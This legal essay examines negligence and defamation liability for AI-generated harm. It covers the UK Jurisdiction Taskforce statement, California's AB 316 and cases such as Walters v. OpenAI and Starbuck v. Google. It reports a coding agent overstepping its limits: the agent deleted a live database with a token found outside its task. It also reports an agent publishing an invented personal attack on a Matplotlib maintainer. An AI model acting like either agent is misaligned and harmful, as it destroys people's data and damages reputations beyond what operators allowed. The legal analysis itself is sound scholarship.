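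These results depend on how much a useful check costs. To catch the mistake on the trader's page, the reader has to look him up in the official register. If that raises the cost to €5 a page, checking the 400 pages costs €2,000, which is still cheap. Checking every page costs €50,000, twice the entire loss, so it would not be worth doing even if the readers caught every error.

The estimate of harm is less certain than the cost of reading. If one false page a year ruins a business and causes €300,000 of damage, the average monthly loss doubles to €50,000, and reading every page at €2 each is worth the money if it prevents more than 40% of that loss. But a page that can ruin a business will nearly always contain an allegation of insolvency or crime, so the case for reading the other 9,600 pages hardly changes.

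When a precaution costs the same for every page, the firm's size does not affect the comparison. The expected harm is €2.50 a page and reading costs €2, whether the firm publishes 100 pages or a million. Size matters when the precaution has a fixed price. Suppose an automatic link to the insolvency register costs €12,000 to build and prevents 60% of the harm. It would save €15,000 in the profile firm's first month, but a competitor with 100 pages a month would save €150 a month and need nearly seven years to recover the cost. A court can therefore reasonably expect a large operator to buy better safeguards, although it should not treat the operator as knowing of each error merely because of its size.

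Few juries do this arithmetic. According to Abungu, they consider the likelihood of harm, its severity and the available precautions, without a formula for combining them. English courts weigh similar factors, and neither country treats a precaution as unnecessary just because it costs slightly more than the harm it would prevent. Hand's comparison is most useful for showing that a firm may have no defence even if it truly couldn't have read everything. The trader's lawyer needs to show only that the firm could have checked the pages most likely to hurt someone.

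Corporate Compliance Insights, a news site for compliance staff, warns that claimants may use a company's internal AI policies as evidence of the proper standard of care. For example, a company that promised human review of every sensitive claim but never provided it would have trouble arguing that such review was unreasonable.

### Whether a check would have caught it

The claimant must also show that the harm would not have happened but for the breach, meaning that the missing precaution would have prevented it. Lawyers call this the *but-for* test.

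A complaint that nobody read the page can fail on this point. An employee would probably have approved the trader's page, so the lack of a reader did not cause his loss. His lawyer should argue that the firm failed to compare the page with the register, a check that would have exposed the mistake at once. A claimant has to pick the precaution that would have worked in their case, even if the operator also neglected several others.

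This is harder to prove when nobody can explain why an AI system acted as it did. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's account of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 legal statement, describes several ways to address the problem in English law. Experts can run simulations with different inputs or safeguards. If they ran the profile agent 100 times with a register check in place and the check stopped the false page in 80 of them, a court could find that the check would probably have stopped the real false page. If the defendant failed to keep records that would have settled the matter, the court may draw inferences in the claimant's favour.

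Sometimes several parties' mistakes combine to cause a loss. Suppose three websites wrongly report that the trader is insolvent, and his lender withdraws credit after seeing two of the reports. No single report was necessary or sufficient for the loss, so each website could argue that the lender would have acted anyway. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that English courts can relax the but-for test in such cases and ask whether each party *materially contributed* to the damage. The Taskforce saw no reason in principle why that approach could not apply to AI.

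### The English legal statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement, drafted by six barristers in consultation with academics and practitioners, starts from the premise that an AI system has no legal personality. It therefore cannot owe a duty or pay damages, and any liability has to fall on a person or company. The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most questions of liability between businesses that deal with each other. For everyone else, the main route is a negligence claim, and in a passage quoted by Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce finds "no conceptual reason" why negligence law cannot apply to AI failures.

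How likely a defendant is to be liable depends on its place in the supply chain. Whittaker, a member of the expert group, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that a careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, as is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. Whittaker adds that the developer of a *foundation model*, a general-purpose model on which others build their products, is usually not liable for uses it could not foresee. A&O Shearman gives the example of software that helps radiologists read scans. Its developer may owe patients a duty if it should have known that the software made harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot.

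A&O Shearman also reports the Taskforce's view that professionals who use AI are likely to be negligent if they don't oversee its outputs at all. The profile firm is not a professional adviser like a doctor or solicitor, and a court would not necessarily hold it to the same standard. But the firm would have difficulty explaining why nobody needed to look at pages accusing people of crimes.

*Vicarious liability* is an employer's liability for wrongs its employees commit at work, and it applies only if the employee is personally liable. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce concludes in its statement that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because an AI system cannot be personally liable. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

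Negligence law has a gap that favours automation. Suppose a company's clerk owes a customer a duty of care and carelessly gives him the wrong instructions for a machine, and he is injured as a result. The company is liable for the clerk's mistake, however well it trained and supervised her. If an AI agent makes the same mistake in her place, the customer must prove that the company itself was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the agent.

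English law partly closes the gap with *non-delegable duties*, which a party cannot discharge by handing the work to someone else. Hospitals owe one to their patients. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the Taskforce's example of an NHS Trust that buys a defective diagnostic tool. The Trust cannot escape liability to an injured patient by blaming the tool's developer, though it can ask the developer to contribute to the damages. But such duties are rare, and an ordinary company giving instructions to customers would not normally owe one.

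Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the UKJT legal statement as saying that developers or operators of agents that act by themselves are "highly likely" to be liable "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The statement does not treat an agent's decision like that of an independent person, which can break the chain of causation between someone else's carelessness and the harm. A knife maker, for instance, is not normally liable for a stabbing. If an agent's decision broke the chain, there might be nobody left to hold responsible, as Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes.

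The words "of the kind in question" align the Taskforce with *Hughes* and help claimants. But according to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce accepts that courts may find it difficult to impose liability for highly autonomous systems without developing the law further.

### California's rule against blaming the AI

California has dealt with part of this by statute. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, in force since January 2026, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which created the section, provides that "it shall not be a defense" that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", and bars defendants from making that argument.

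The rule removes less than it seems to. When the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) analysed the bill, it knew of no defendant who had used the defence successfully. Claimants must still prove every element of their case. The section also expressly allows:

- any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability
- evidence that another person or entity was partly at fault

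The version before the committee in June 2025 did not contain this list. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had objected that the bill might prevent defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. According to a later analysis of the bill, the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), amendments in September clarified which defences and evidence remained available.

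So the profile firm could not avoid blame in a Californian court by arguing that the agent wrote the page by itself. It could use the same evidence about the agent's behaviour to argue that no reasonable publisher would have foreseen the mistake. A judge will have to distinguish between the two arguments, which will sometimes be difficult. Only the second opens the firm to questions about what it tested and what it knew, and if it had measured its own error rate, the answers could weaken its defence.

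### Dividing the fault

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, and the database was hosted by Railway, a cloud company. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that its login details did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token, a kind of password for software, that it had found in a file unrelated to its job.

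The deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups stored with the database. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that the disruption lasted 30 hours and that PocketOS has since got its data back. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, blamed failures at two of his suppliers. The "confession" was the agent's list of the safety rules it had broken. It is poor evidence of why the agent acted, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything afterwards. It does suggest that the agent had been given the rules and that written rules were not a sufficient safeguard.

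Anyone who gives a coding agent access to a live system can foresee that it might delete something important, so this kind of harm was foreseeable even though nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of events. Deciding who should have prevented the harm is harder, because each company could see a different part of the problem.

| Party | What it was best placed to know | Precaution a court might consider |
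|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, which developed the model | How often the model takes destructive steps that nobody asked for | Further training, and warnings to companies that build on the model |
| Cursor, which developed the agent | When the agent asks for permission | Confirmation by a person before any deletion |
| Railway, which hosted the data | What the token allowed its holder to do | Narrower tokens, and a delay before deletion becomes final |
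| PocketOS, which ran the agent | Where its tokens and backups were | Keeping the token out of the agent's reach, and a backup elsewhere |

PocketOS was both the operator and the user here, but these are often different people. The user's share of the fault depends on the instruction. Asking an agent to do a routine job in a test environment is harmless, but telling it to "delete whatever is in the way" is risky. The shares also depend on what the parties told each other. If a developer knows that its agent deletes the wrong thing once in every 2,000 jobs and doesn't disclose this, an operator who trusted the agent looks much less careless. If the developer published the figure and the operator then switched off the confirmation step, the operator bears most of the blame.

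If a car rental company lost $20,000 in bookings and sued, its contract with PocketOS would probably decide much of the claim and might cap the damages. If several companies were liable in negligence for the same loss, an English court could order any of them to pay the whole sum, and that company could then recover a fair share from the others under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. Many American courts would instead assign each party a percentage of the fault. California's statute allows evidence about the fault of other people and entities, but its ban on the autonomy defence should stop a defendant from asking a jury to assign part of the fault to the agent, which has no money to pay the rental company.

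If PocketOS itself sued its suppliers, its own carelessness would reduce its damages. If it lost $100,000 and was 60% at fault, it would recover at most $40,000. In English law, this is *contributory negligence*, and Pinsent Masons reports that the Taskforce would apply it to users who ignore warnings or fail to step in when errors first appear.

Railway patched its safeguards after the deletion, according to the AI Incident Database. American federal courts generally do not admit evidence of such repairs to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise delay them. A&O Shearman notes with some surprise that the Taskforce thinks an application developer who has issued updates to reduce a risk may be more likely to owe a duty of care. A developer who stopped issuing updates to avoid owing that duty would take a greater risk, since a court could find that it owed the duty anyway and had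 breached it.

### When reasonable care is not enough

The main objection to relying on negligence is that some harm will happen however careful everyone is. A claimant has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and courts do not normally accept "you should never have used AI" as one. Without fault, in the Taskforce's words, quoted by Freshfields, "the risk of harm lies where it falls". If the profile firm checks its 400 riskiest pages, which is all that Hand's test requires, and catches three of the five harmful ones, the other two still cause €10,000 of harm a month. The victims bear that loss, €120,000 a year, themselves.

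Negligence law also does little to limit how many pages the firm publishes. Suppose the service makes a profit of €6,000 a month after paying for its checks. If the firm had to compensate everyone it harmed, it would lose €4,000 a month and would have to shrink the service, improve it or close it. Under negligence law it can continue indefinitely. That is not always a bad result, because suppliers who use the profiles to avoid bankrupt customers may save far more than the €10,000 a month that compensation would cost, and those savings don't appear in the firm's accounts.

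Defenders of negligence have several replies. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, criticises the habit of treating AI as uniquely disruptive and points out that human decisions are imperfect too. The law has never required compensation for every mistake a careful person makes. An article in Lawfare argues that strict liability and product liability focus on the technology rather than the people who make it, which lets engineers dissociate themselves from the harm. That seems a weak reason to leave victims uncompensated, since an employer that must pay for every accident will soon raise the matter with its engineers.

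Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but borrow a *malfunction doctrine* from product liability, so that a court could infer carelessness from a model's behavior. If an agent doing a routine job in a test environment deleted a live database, the claimant would not have to identify the engineering mistake that caused it. This would help people who cannot afford experts or access a developer's files. It would not help the two remaining victims of a profile firm that took care, unless courts made the inference so hard to rebut that it became strict liability in practice.

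The level of care that counts as reasonable will also rise as checks become cheaper. If a second AI model could compare each page with the public registers for €0.05, checking all 10,000 would cost €500 a month, and preventing one harmful page every ten months would cover the cost. The firm could then no longer justify leaving the other 9,600 pages unchecked.

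## Defamation by text that no one read

The trader whom the profile firm wrongly called insolvent would probably lose an ordinary negligence claim in England or the United States, because his only loss was financial. His better claim is for defamation, the legal wrong of damaging someone's reputation with a false statement. Newspapers, libraries and bookshops have always distributed more text than their owners could read, so courts dealt with unread text long before AI.

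### Publication and meaning

*Publication* in defamation law means communicating a statement to at least one person other than its subject. The profile firm published its page as soon as one supplier opened it. A chatbot's answer to a single user is a harder case. The law firm Benesch asks whether the publisher is the platform, the user who typed the question or no one. In a 2023 court brief, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is a tool that assists its users, so one user's request for an answer is not publication. An operator whose agent posts on a public website can hardly make that argument.

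English judges have not always treated the operator of software as the publisher of its output. In *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), Mr Justice Eady held that Google had not published the short extracts in its search results, because software had selected them and nobody at Google had chosen the words. But those extracts repeated another website's text, so the ruling would be hard to apply to an agent that composes a new sentence on its operator's instructions. Inforrm, a media law blog, still lists who the publisher is among the hardest questions about AI in English defamation law.

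A statement has a *defamatory meaning* if it would make ordinary readers think less of the person it describes. In American law, readers must also be able to take it as fact, so a pure opinion or an obvious joke doesn't count. "This trader is insolvent" meets both conditions.

### Fault in the United States

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that a public official suing for defamation must prove *actual malice* by clear and convincing evidence. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, whether or not they acted out of spite. The Court later extended the rule to public figures, such as celebrities and people who take a leading part in a public controversy.

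In New York Times v. Sullivan, the newspaper had printed an advertisement that contained several mistakes about how officials in Alabama had treated civil rights protesters. News reports in its own files contradicted the advertisement, but nobody had compared the two. The Court held that the files did not prove knowledge, because the people responsible for publishing the advertisement had to know of the mistakes themselves. If an automated agent publishes a claim that a business is insolvent after logging that the official register lists it as solvent, the operator could make the same argument about the log.

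The Court explained recklessness in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968). A candidate for office had read out on television, without checking it, another man's false accusation that a deputy sheriff took money from a union official. The Court ruled for the candidate because a claimant must show that the defendant "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the truth. Failure to investigate is not enough to prove this. But a defendant cannot win merely by swearing he believed the story, and a jury may disbelieve him if he made it up or it was wildly improbable.

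This test favours the profile firm. Nobody there had serious doubts about the trader's page, and a 0.5% error rate is no reason to have them. The head of publishing would be at greater legal risk if she knew that 60% of the agent's insolvency notices were wrong, because she would then have reason to doubt every notice, even without reading any.

Private claimants have an easier task. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), states may set their own standard of liability for these claims as long as it requires some fault, and most states require negligence. If the statement concerns a matter of public interest, a claimant who proves only negligence must also prove actual harm.

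The nearest Supreme Court precedent for the trader is *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985). A credit agency told five subscribers that a Vermont building contractor had filed for bankruptcy. A 17-year-old student employed by the agency to go through court filings had mistaken a former employee's bankruptcy for the company's. The agency usually checked such reports with the business, but it had not checked this one. The Court upheld $50,000 in compensatory and $300,000 in punitive damages without proof of actual malice, because a confidential credit report was not a matter of public concern. The profile firm would reply that its page was open to everyone and useful to any supplier, so the trader could not count on the same treatment.

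### Strict liability and its defences in England

In English defamation law, the claimant does not have to prove that the publisher was careless, and the publisher has to prove that the statement was substantially true. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper ran a humorous sketch about an invented churchwarden called Artemus Jones. A real barrister of that name sued, and the House of Lords upheld his award of £1,750 even though the barrister accepted that nobody at the paper had meant him. Since 2013, claimants have also had to show serious harm to their reputation, which for a business means serious financial loss.

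In English law, the publisher's state of mind matters mainly to the defences, and an operator that read nothing will struggle with some of them. A publisher can defend a false statement on a matter of public interest if it reasonably believed that publishing the statement was in the public interest. A firm that did not know the statement existed had no such belief. The defence of honest opinion fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion, unless the defendant was publishing someone else's. The lack of a human reader is therefore often a problem for the defendant in England, whereas in an American court it is a problem for the claimant, who has to prove the defendant's state of mind.

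*Innocent dissemination* is the defence for people who merely pass on other people's words. In *Vizetelly v Mudie's Select Library* (1900), a lending library kept circulating a book after the publisher had advertised in the trade press for the return of all copies. Nobody at the library had seen the notice or read the book, and one of its directors admitted that it was cheaper to risk an occasional lawsuit than to pay a reader. The library lost. Section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996 now protects a defendant who

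- was not the author, editor or commercial publisher of the statement
- took reasonable care over its publication
- did not know, and had no reason to believe, that they were helping to publish something defamatory.

The profile firm fails the first condition because its business is issuing material to the public. A hobbyist whose agent keeps a blog has a better chance of meeting it, since he could say that he neither wrote the post nor decided to publish it. The claimant would answer that anyone who lets an agent publish freely has made that decision in advance. Even if he won on that point, the hobbyist would still have to show that he took reasonable care.

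The rule on *offers of amends* does favour a firm that did not read what it published. The publisher offers a correction, an apology and compensation. If the claimant refuses, the offer is a defence unless he proves that the publisher knew or had reason to believe that the statement was false and defamatory of him. The firm is therefore fairly safe if it promptly corrects the trader's page and offers to pay, but not if it spends three months arguing.

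### The Kiel business register

A German court has decided a case very similar to the trader's. An online business information service used software to collect official notices about companies and add them to each company's entry, with no human check. The software attached a notice to the wrong company, so the service told its users that a solvent business was about to be struck off the register for having no assets. When the company complained, the service removed the entry but would not give the legally binding promise not to repeat the statement that German claimants normally ask for.

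On 29 February 2024 the Kiel Regional Court ordered the service to stop making the statement. The service had argued that the process was automatic and involved no person. The court replied that the service had deliberately chosen to use the software to answer its users' queries, and held it directly responsible for the result, as if a person had made the entry.

The Kiel court's order did not depend on fault. German law allows a court to forbid a statement that unlawfully injures a company's reputation even if the publisher took every care, and one unlawful publication normally raises a presumption that it will happen again. The court's reasoning is therefore a good answer to the defence that a computer produced the statement, but because damages do depend on fault, it doesn't show how much checking a publisher has to do to avoid paying compensation.

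### Walters v. OpenAI

The first reasoned US ruling on defamation by an AI system came from a Georgia trial court in *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist who wrote about guns and sat on the Second Amendment Foundation's board, was looking into the foundation's lawsuit against Washington State's attorney general. He already had a press release and a copy of the complaint, but he also asked ChatGPT for a summary.

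Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) recounts that Riehl first pasted passages from the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. When he then supplied a link, ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but after several more attempts it produced a summary anyway. In that summary, the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money as the foundation's treasurer. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl established within an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

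Judge Tracie Cason ended the case on 19 May 2025 without a trial, for three reasons, each sufficient by itself.

The output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. He had seen OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, knew from experience that some of its output was made up, and had just received a reply stating that ChatGPT could not read the document.

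Walters also failed to prove fault. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and OpenAI's expert testified, without contradiction, that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. Cason classed Walters as a public figure on gun rights, so Walters had to prove actual malice as well. He had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew this answer would probably be false.

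Finally, Walters had no damages to recover. He admitted that the answer had not harmed him. Georgia law allows punitive damages only to a claimant who has asked for a correction, and he had never asked OpenAI for one.

Walters had argued that releasing ChatGPT was negligent in itself, because OpenAI knew that it would sometimes produce false statements. Cason replied, in a passage quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog, that no court had held a publisher negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". Walters's argument would impose strict liability, because OpenAI would have to pay for every error its language model made, however careful the company was.

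This is surely right in principle, since every newspaper editor knows that tomorrow's edition will contain mistakes. But it only means that a claimant needs something more than the error rate. A friend-of-the-court brief reported in Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* suggested that this might be a particular design decision that would have prevented the output, but Walters did not identify one.

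### Publishing to the world without a warning

The trader can easily identify a check that the firm skipped. It did not compare insolvency notices, the kind of statement most likely to ruin someone, with the official register. His complaint is about that omission, not about the firm's use of an imperfect system.

The court in *Walters* also relied heavily on OpenAI's warnings, which had reached the only reader. The profile firm's pages carry no warnings, and the firm wants suppliers to rely on those pages. If it added a line at the bottom saying that profiles may contain errors, a supplier might never scroll down to it, and someone who received a screenshot would not see it. A prominent label beside the allegation ("unverified: check the register") would help more, but it would make the profile less useful to customers, who are paying to avoid checking the register themselves.

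AEI, a Washington think tank, welcomes the Georgia ruling because it encourages AI companies to be open about their products' flaws. It does, but companies can add a warning at almost no expense, and the warning doesn't help the person defamed if readers ignore it. Inforrm adds that as the systems improve, readers may come to trust AI answers despite the warnings, which would make it harder to argue that nobody took the words as fact.

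The evidence about OpenAI's efforts does not apply to an operator either. Those efforts went into making the model more accurate, and an operator that rents the model still has to decide what to publish and what to check. Eric Goldman's blog also points out that a company as large as OpenAI largely sets its industry's standard and so will always meet it. In ordinary negligence cases, American courts have long said that a whole industry can be careless. It would be odd if AI companies alone could set their own legal standard by all doing the same thing.

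In *Defamation in the AI Age*, Lambert (2025) lists questions that the Georgia court did not have to answer. He asks what would happen if many people received the output, if they believed it, if the claimant could prove a concrete loss, or if the claimant had told the company about the problem. Two other disputes, both with Google, raise most of these questions.

### Wolf River Electric

In late 2024, Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer in Minnesota, found that customers were cancelling contracts. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, had falsely said that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. According to the company's complaint, none of the sources cited in the summaries contained the claim.

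Wolf River sued in state court in March 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the company's case as much stronger than earlier ones, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and can point to lost business. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract on 5 March 2025 after reading the false claim, even though the chief executive had told him it was untrue.

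So far the parties have fought mainly over which court should hear the case. Google received the complaint on 14 March, with a letter that put the plaintiff's 2024 losses at $24.7 million. It had 30 days from then to move the case to federal court but took 87. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts, and no ruling on fault appears to have followed.

The date of that letter will matter when one does, because from 14 March 2025 at the latest, Google knew exactly which statement Wolf River objected to and why. But the $24.7 million relates to 2024. Unless somebody had complained earlier, Wolf River will have to show that Google was careless before it knew of the problem, perhaps by failing to check whether the sources in a summary supported an accusation against a named business. It should be much easier to blame Google for any false summary it displayed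 after the letter.

### Robby Starbuck

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He said he had told Meta about the mistake in August 2024. They settled within four months, so no court ruled on what Meta had known.

Starbuck sued Google in October 2025. Judge Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refused to dismiss the claim on 24 July 2026. At this stage a Delaware judge has to assume that the claimant's allegations are true and ask only whether he could possibly win. On that basis, these are the warnings that Google received:

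| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 December 2023 | Starbuck posted on X that Google's chatbot, Bard, was spreading falsehoods about him. He tagged Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. |
| 8 February 2024 | Google merged Bard into its newer system, Gemini. |
| 22 February 2024 | Starbuck complained on X again, and a senior director in Google's AI divisions began following his account. |
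| 24 February 2024 | The employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. |
| 31 July and 12 August 2025 | Google's legal department received written complaints. |
| 14 August to 17 October 2025 | Google's AI made the 22 statements over which Starbuck is suing, including that he had been accused of raping a minor and that he had shot a man in the leg. |

The parties agreed for purposes of the motion that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must prove actual malice. Google relied on *Walters* and its own disclaimers. Adams replied that the Georgia judge had decided *Walters* after both sides had gathered evidence, whereas she did not yet know what warnings Google's users had seen. She added that nobody at OpenAI could have known that the answer about Walters would probably be false, but Starbuck says he warned Google before it published any of the 22 statements.

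Some of Starbuck's other evidence is much weaker. He relies on an "admission" generated by Google's own AI that Google deliberately designed it to damage people whose politics its executives disliked, and on another answer that 2,843,917 users had received falsehoods about him. Adams declined to rule out, before any evidence was in, that the system could examine its own programming and report on it accurately. That is generous even for this stage, since Starbuck himself alleges that the system generates falsehoods.

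Adams also noted that inventing sources can support a finding of actual malice, and Starbuck says the AI invented sources. The inference is sound for human writers, since a journalist who makes up a source knows it doesn't exist. It doesn't hold when a model makes up the source and nobody at the company sees it. The complaints are better evidence of actual malice because people read them.

Starbuck will eventually have to show that the people responsible for the publication had the guilty knowledge, as the claimant in *New York Times v. Sullivan* had to. Google objects that its lawyers, not its engineers, received the letters. Adams would not assume that the legal department had no responsibility for what the AI published. If courts accepted Google's objection at trial, a company could protect itself by keeping complaints from its engineers.

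### What a complaint changes

Once the trader writes to complain, the profile firm has more than general knowledge, because it knows which sentence he disputes and why. The firm does not have to believe him, since people often deny things that are true, and American courts do not treat a bare denial as proof that the publisher had serious doubts. A letter enclosing an extract from the insolvency register would be stronger evidence of such doubts. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), a newspaper accused a candidate for judge of offering favours to a witness. It had not listened to a tape recording he had provided or interviewed the person most likely to know the truth. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the newspaper because deliberately avoiding the truth is worse than merely failing to investigate.

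A letter of complaint cannot change what the firm knew when it first published the page. In English law, that earlier knowledge hardly affects the firm's liability, and a distributor that had a defence can lose it by doing nothing after a complaint. In *Godfrey v Demon Internet* (1999), an internet provider received a fax saying that a message on its server was a forgery but left the message there for about ten days, so it could not use the section 1 defence for that period. In American law, actual malice must exist at the time of publication, and courts often treat leaving an old web page online as part of the original publication.

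When a statement is published again, courts look again at what the publisher knew. In 2018 *Esquire* ran an article by Ryan Lizza about Congressman Devin Nunes's family dairy farm. Nunes sued, saying the article falsely implied that he had conspired to hide the farm's use of undocumented workers. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that he had not adequately alleged that the article was originally published with actual malice. But Lizza had tweeted a link to it after Nunes sued, when he knew of Nunes's denial, and the court let the claim over the tweet proceed. Nunes later lost the case.

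AI systems publish new statements far more often than journalists do. A chatbot makes one every time someone asks it a question, and an agent may rewrite the trader's profile every Monday. Taking down the old page therefore achieves little if nobody fixes the cause of the error. Suppose the agent repeats the false claim in one rewrite out of ten. Any single new page will probably omit it, but the chance of at least one repetition over a year is 99.6% (1 − 0.9⁵²). Unlike the firm's general error rate, this figure concerns a known falsehood about a known person.

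The repetition will probably use different words. The companies in a German case against Google got an answer similar in substance to the earlier ones after sending a formal legal warning, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. Rewording should not help the publisher, because what it knows to be false is the accusation and not a string of words. American courts look at the gist of a statement when they decide whether it is true, and it would make sense to do the same for knowledge. German orders against a statement also cover versions with the same essential content, and English ones commonly extend to "similar words". The harder cases are those in which the accusation itself changes:

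| Later statement by the firm's agent | Does the firm know that it is false? |
|---|---|
| The trader "cannot pay his debts" | Yes; this is the same accusation in other words |
| The trader has a conviction for fraud | Not from his letter, though the letter suggests that the agent confuses him with someone else |
| Another trader, who shares a name with a bankrupt, is insolvent | No, but the letter is good evidence that the firm should have fixed the cause |

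Starbuck's list contains both sorts. Google's AI linked him to the Capitol riot on 15, 20, 21 and 27 August 2025. If the letter Google received on 12 August mentioned the riot, all four statements repeated a falsehood that Google already knew about. The story about the shooting first appears on the list on 17 October, and Google could not have learned from a letter about the riot that this story was false. But it might have learned that almost anything the system produced about Starbuck was unreliable. After enough complaints of falsehoods about one person, a jury could find that the people responsible had serious doubts about every accusation against him, including ones they had not yet seen.

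Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how it could have stopped the statements. Adams found no binding authority that required him to, but the question will come up again. The profile firm can have a person review every draft about the trader. A chatbot company can't do that with millions of conversations, and a filter that looks for particular words will miss paraphrases. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to print certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. Blocking a name prevents false statements about that person, but it also stops the system from saying anything true about them or anyone who shares the name.

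None of this helps if no person reads the complaint. Suppose the firm has a second agent answer its email, and that agent thanks the trader and closes the matter. Under the actual malice rule, the firm could say that nobody learned of the mistake, and the trader would have to prove that the firm had set up its inbox to avoid knowing. A private claimant would have less trouble, since a publisher that arranges for nobody to see complaints is careless by almost any standard.

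### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent wrote and published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. The agent's operator had not told it to attack him. According to Shambaugh's blog post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he had turned down the agent's code contribution because the project wanted a human to take responsibility for each change. The agent then looked up his past work and published a post with his name in the title, which accused him of hypocrisy and prejudice and attributed his decision to insecurity. Shambaugh says the agent's post presented invented details as fact.

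The operator had reportedly given the agent broad freedom to find bugs, submit fixes, respond to comments and write a blog, and did not read the post before it was published. He later came forward anonymously and said the agent's standing instructions were to hold strong opinions and not back down.

To bring a defamation claim in the United States, Shambaugh would need a false statement of fact that damaged his reputation. Much of the post would not qualify, because calling someone insecure or prejudiced is usually an opinion. Suppose the post had falsely said that he took money to reject the agent's code. What would the operator have had to know to be liable?

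If Shambaugh were a public figure, the operator would be liable only if he knew the bribery allegation was false or seriously doubted it. The operator had never seen the allegation, so a suit over the original post would almost certainly fail. But Shambaugh is probably a private figure. Maintaining a popular program does not by itself make someone a public figure, and the Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that a defendant cannot make someone a public figure by attacking them.

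A private claimant would need to show only that a reasonable operator would have foreseen that the agent might publish false accusations about someone, and would have taken precautions. The operator need not have foreseen the dispute over Matplotlib. He had given a blog to an agent that sometimes invents facts, told it to argue with people and sent it where strangers would regularly reject its work. Holding back any post that named a person would have taken him a few minutes a week. An operator who had asked only for bug fixes, and whose agent opened a blog on its own, would have a much better defence.

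*Acting with AI* divides the episode into stages: the operator authorised a lawful project, the agent turned a rejection into a personal attack, and the agent published the attack without anyone's confirmation. On this view, the operator's share of the blame depends on how much freedom he knowingly gave the agent and whether he ignored warning signs. The developer may bear the main responsibility if the agent's design allowed such posts without review. Permission to "send replies autonomously" would not cover making up accusations. A court could hold a failure to keep logs against the party responsible for them.

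The paper is weakest on agents that drift from their task. It compares such an agent to an employee who goes off on business of his own, so that the user is no longer answerable for what it does. That is too lenient toward a user who set up the blog and left it unattended. In defamation law, a publisher's own careless choices are enough for liability, and the developer's mistakes need not excuse them.

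The operator's legal position would have become much worse once Shambaugh objected publicly. If the operator read the objection, he knew which statements were in dispute and could check them against the public record of the code review. If he had then let the agent write a second post repeating the invented bribe, Shambaugh could argue that even the actual malice test was met, although the operator had read neither post.

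## Safe harbours for platforms and the question of whose words they are

The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh published its post on a website, and the company that stored the site had presumably not read the post either. Such a company is a *host*, a service that stores or displays content that others supply. American and EU law both give hosts a *safe harbour*, statutory protection from liability for that content, because no host could read everything its users upload.

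An operator whose agent writes its own pages can usually get the same safe-harbour protection as a platform only if the words count as someone else's.

### Two designs

In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York judge treated an online service as the publisher of everything on its message boards, partly because it screened them for offensive posts. The ruling gave services a reason not to screen posts. Congress removed that incentive a year later with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

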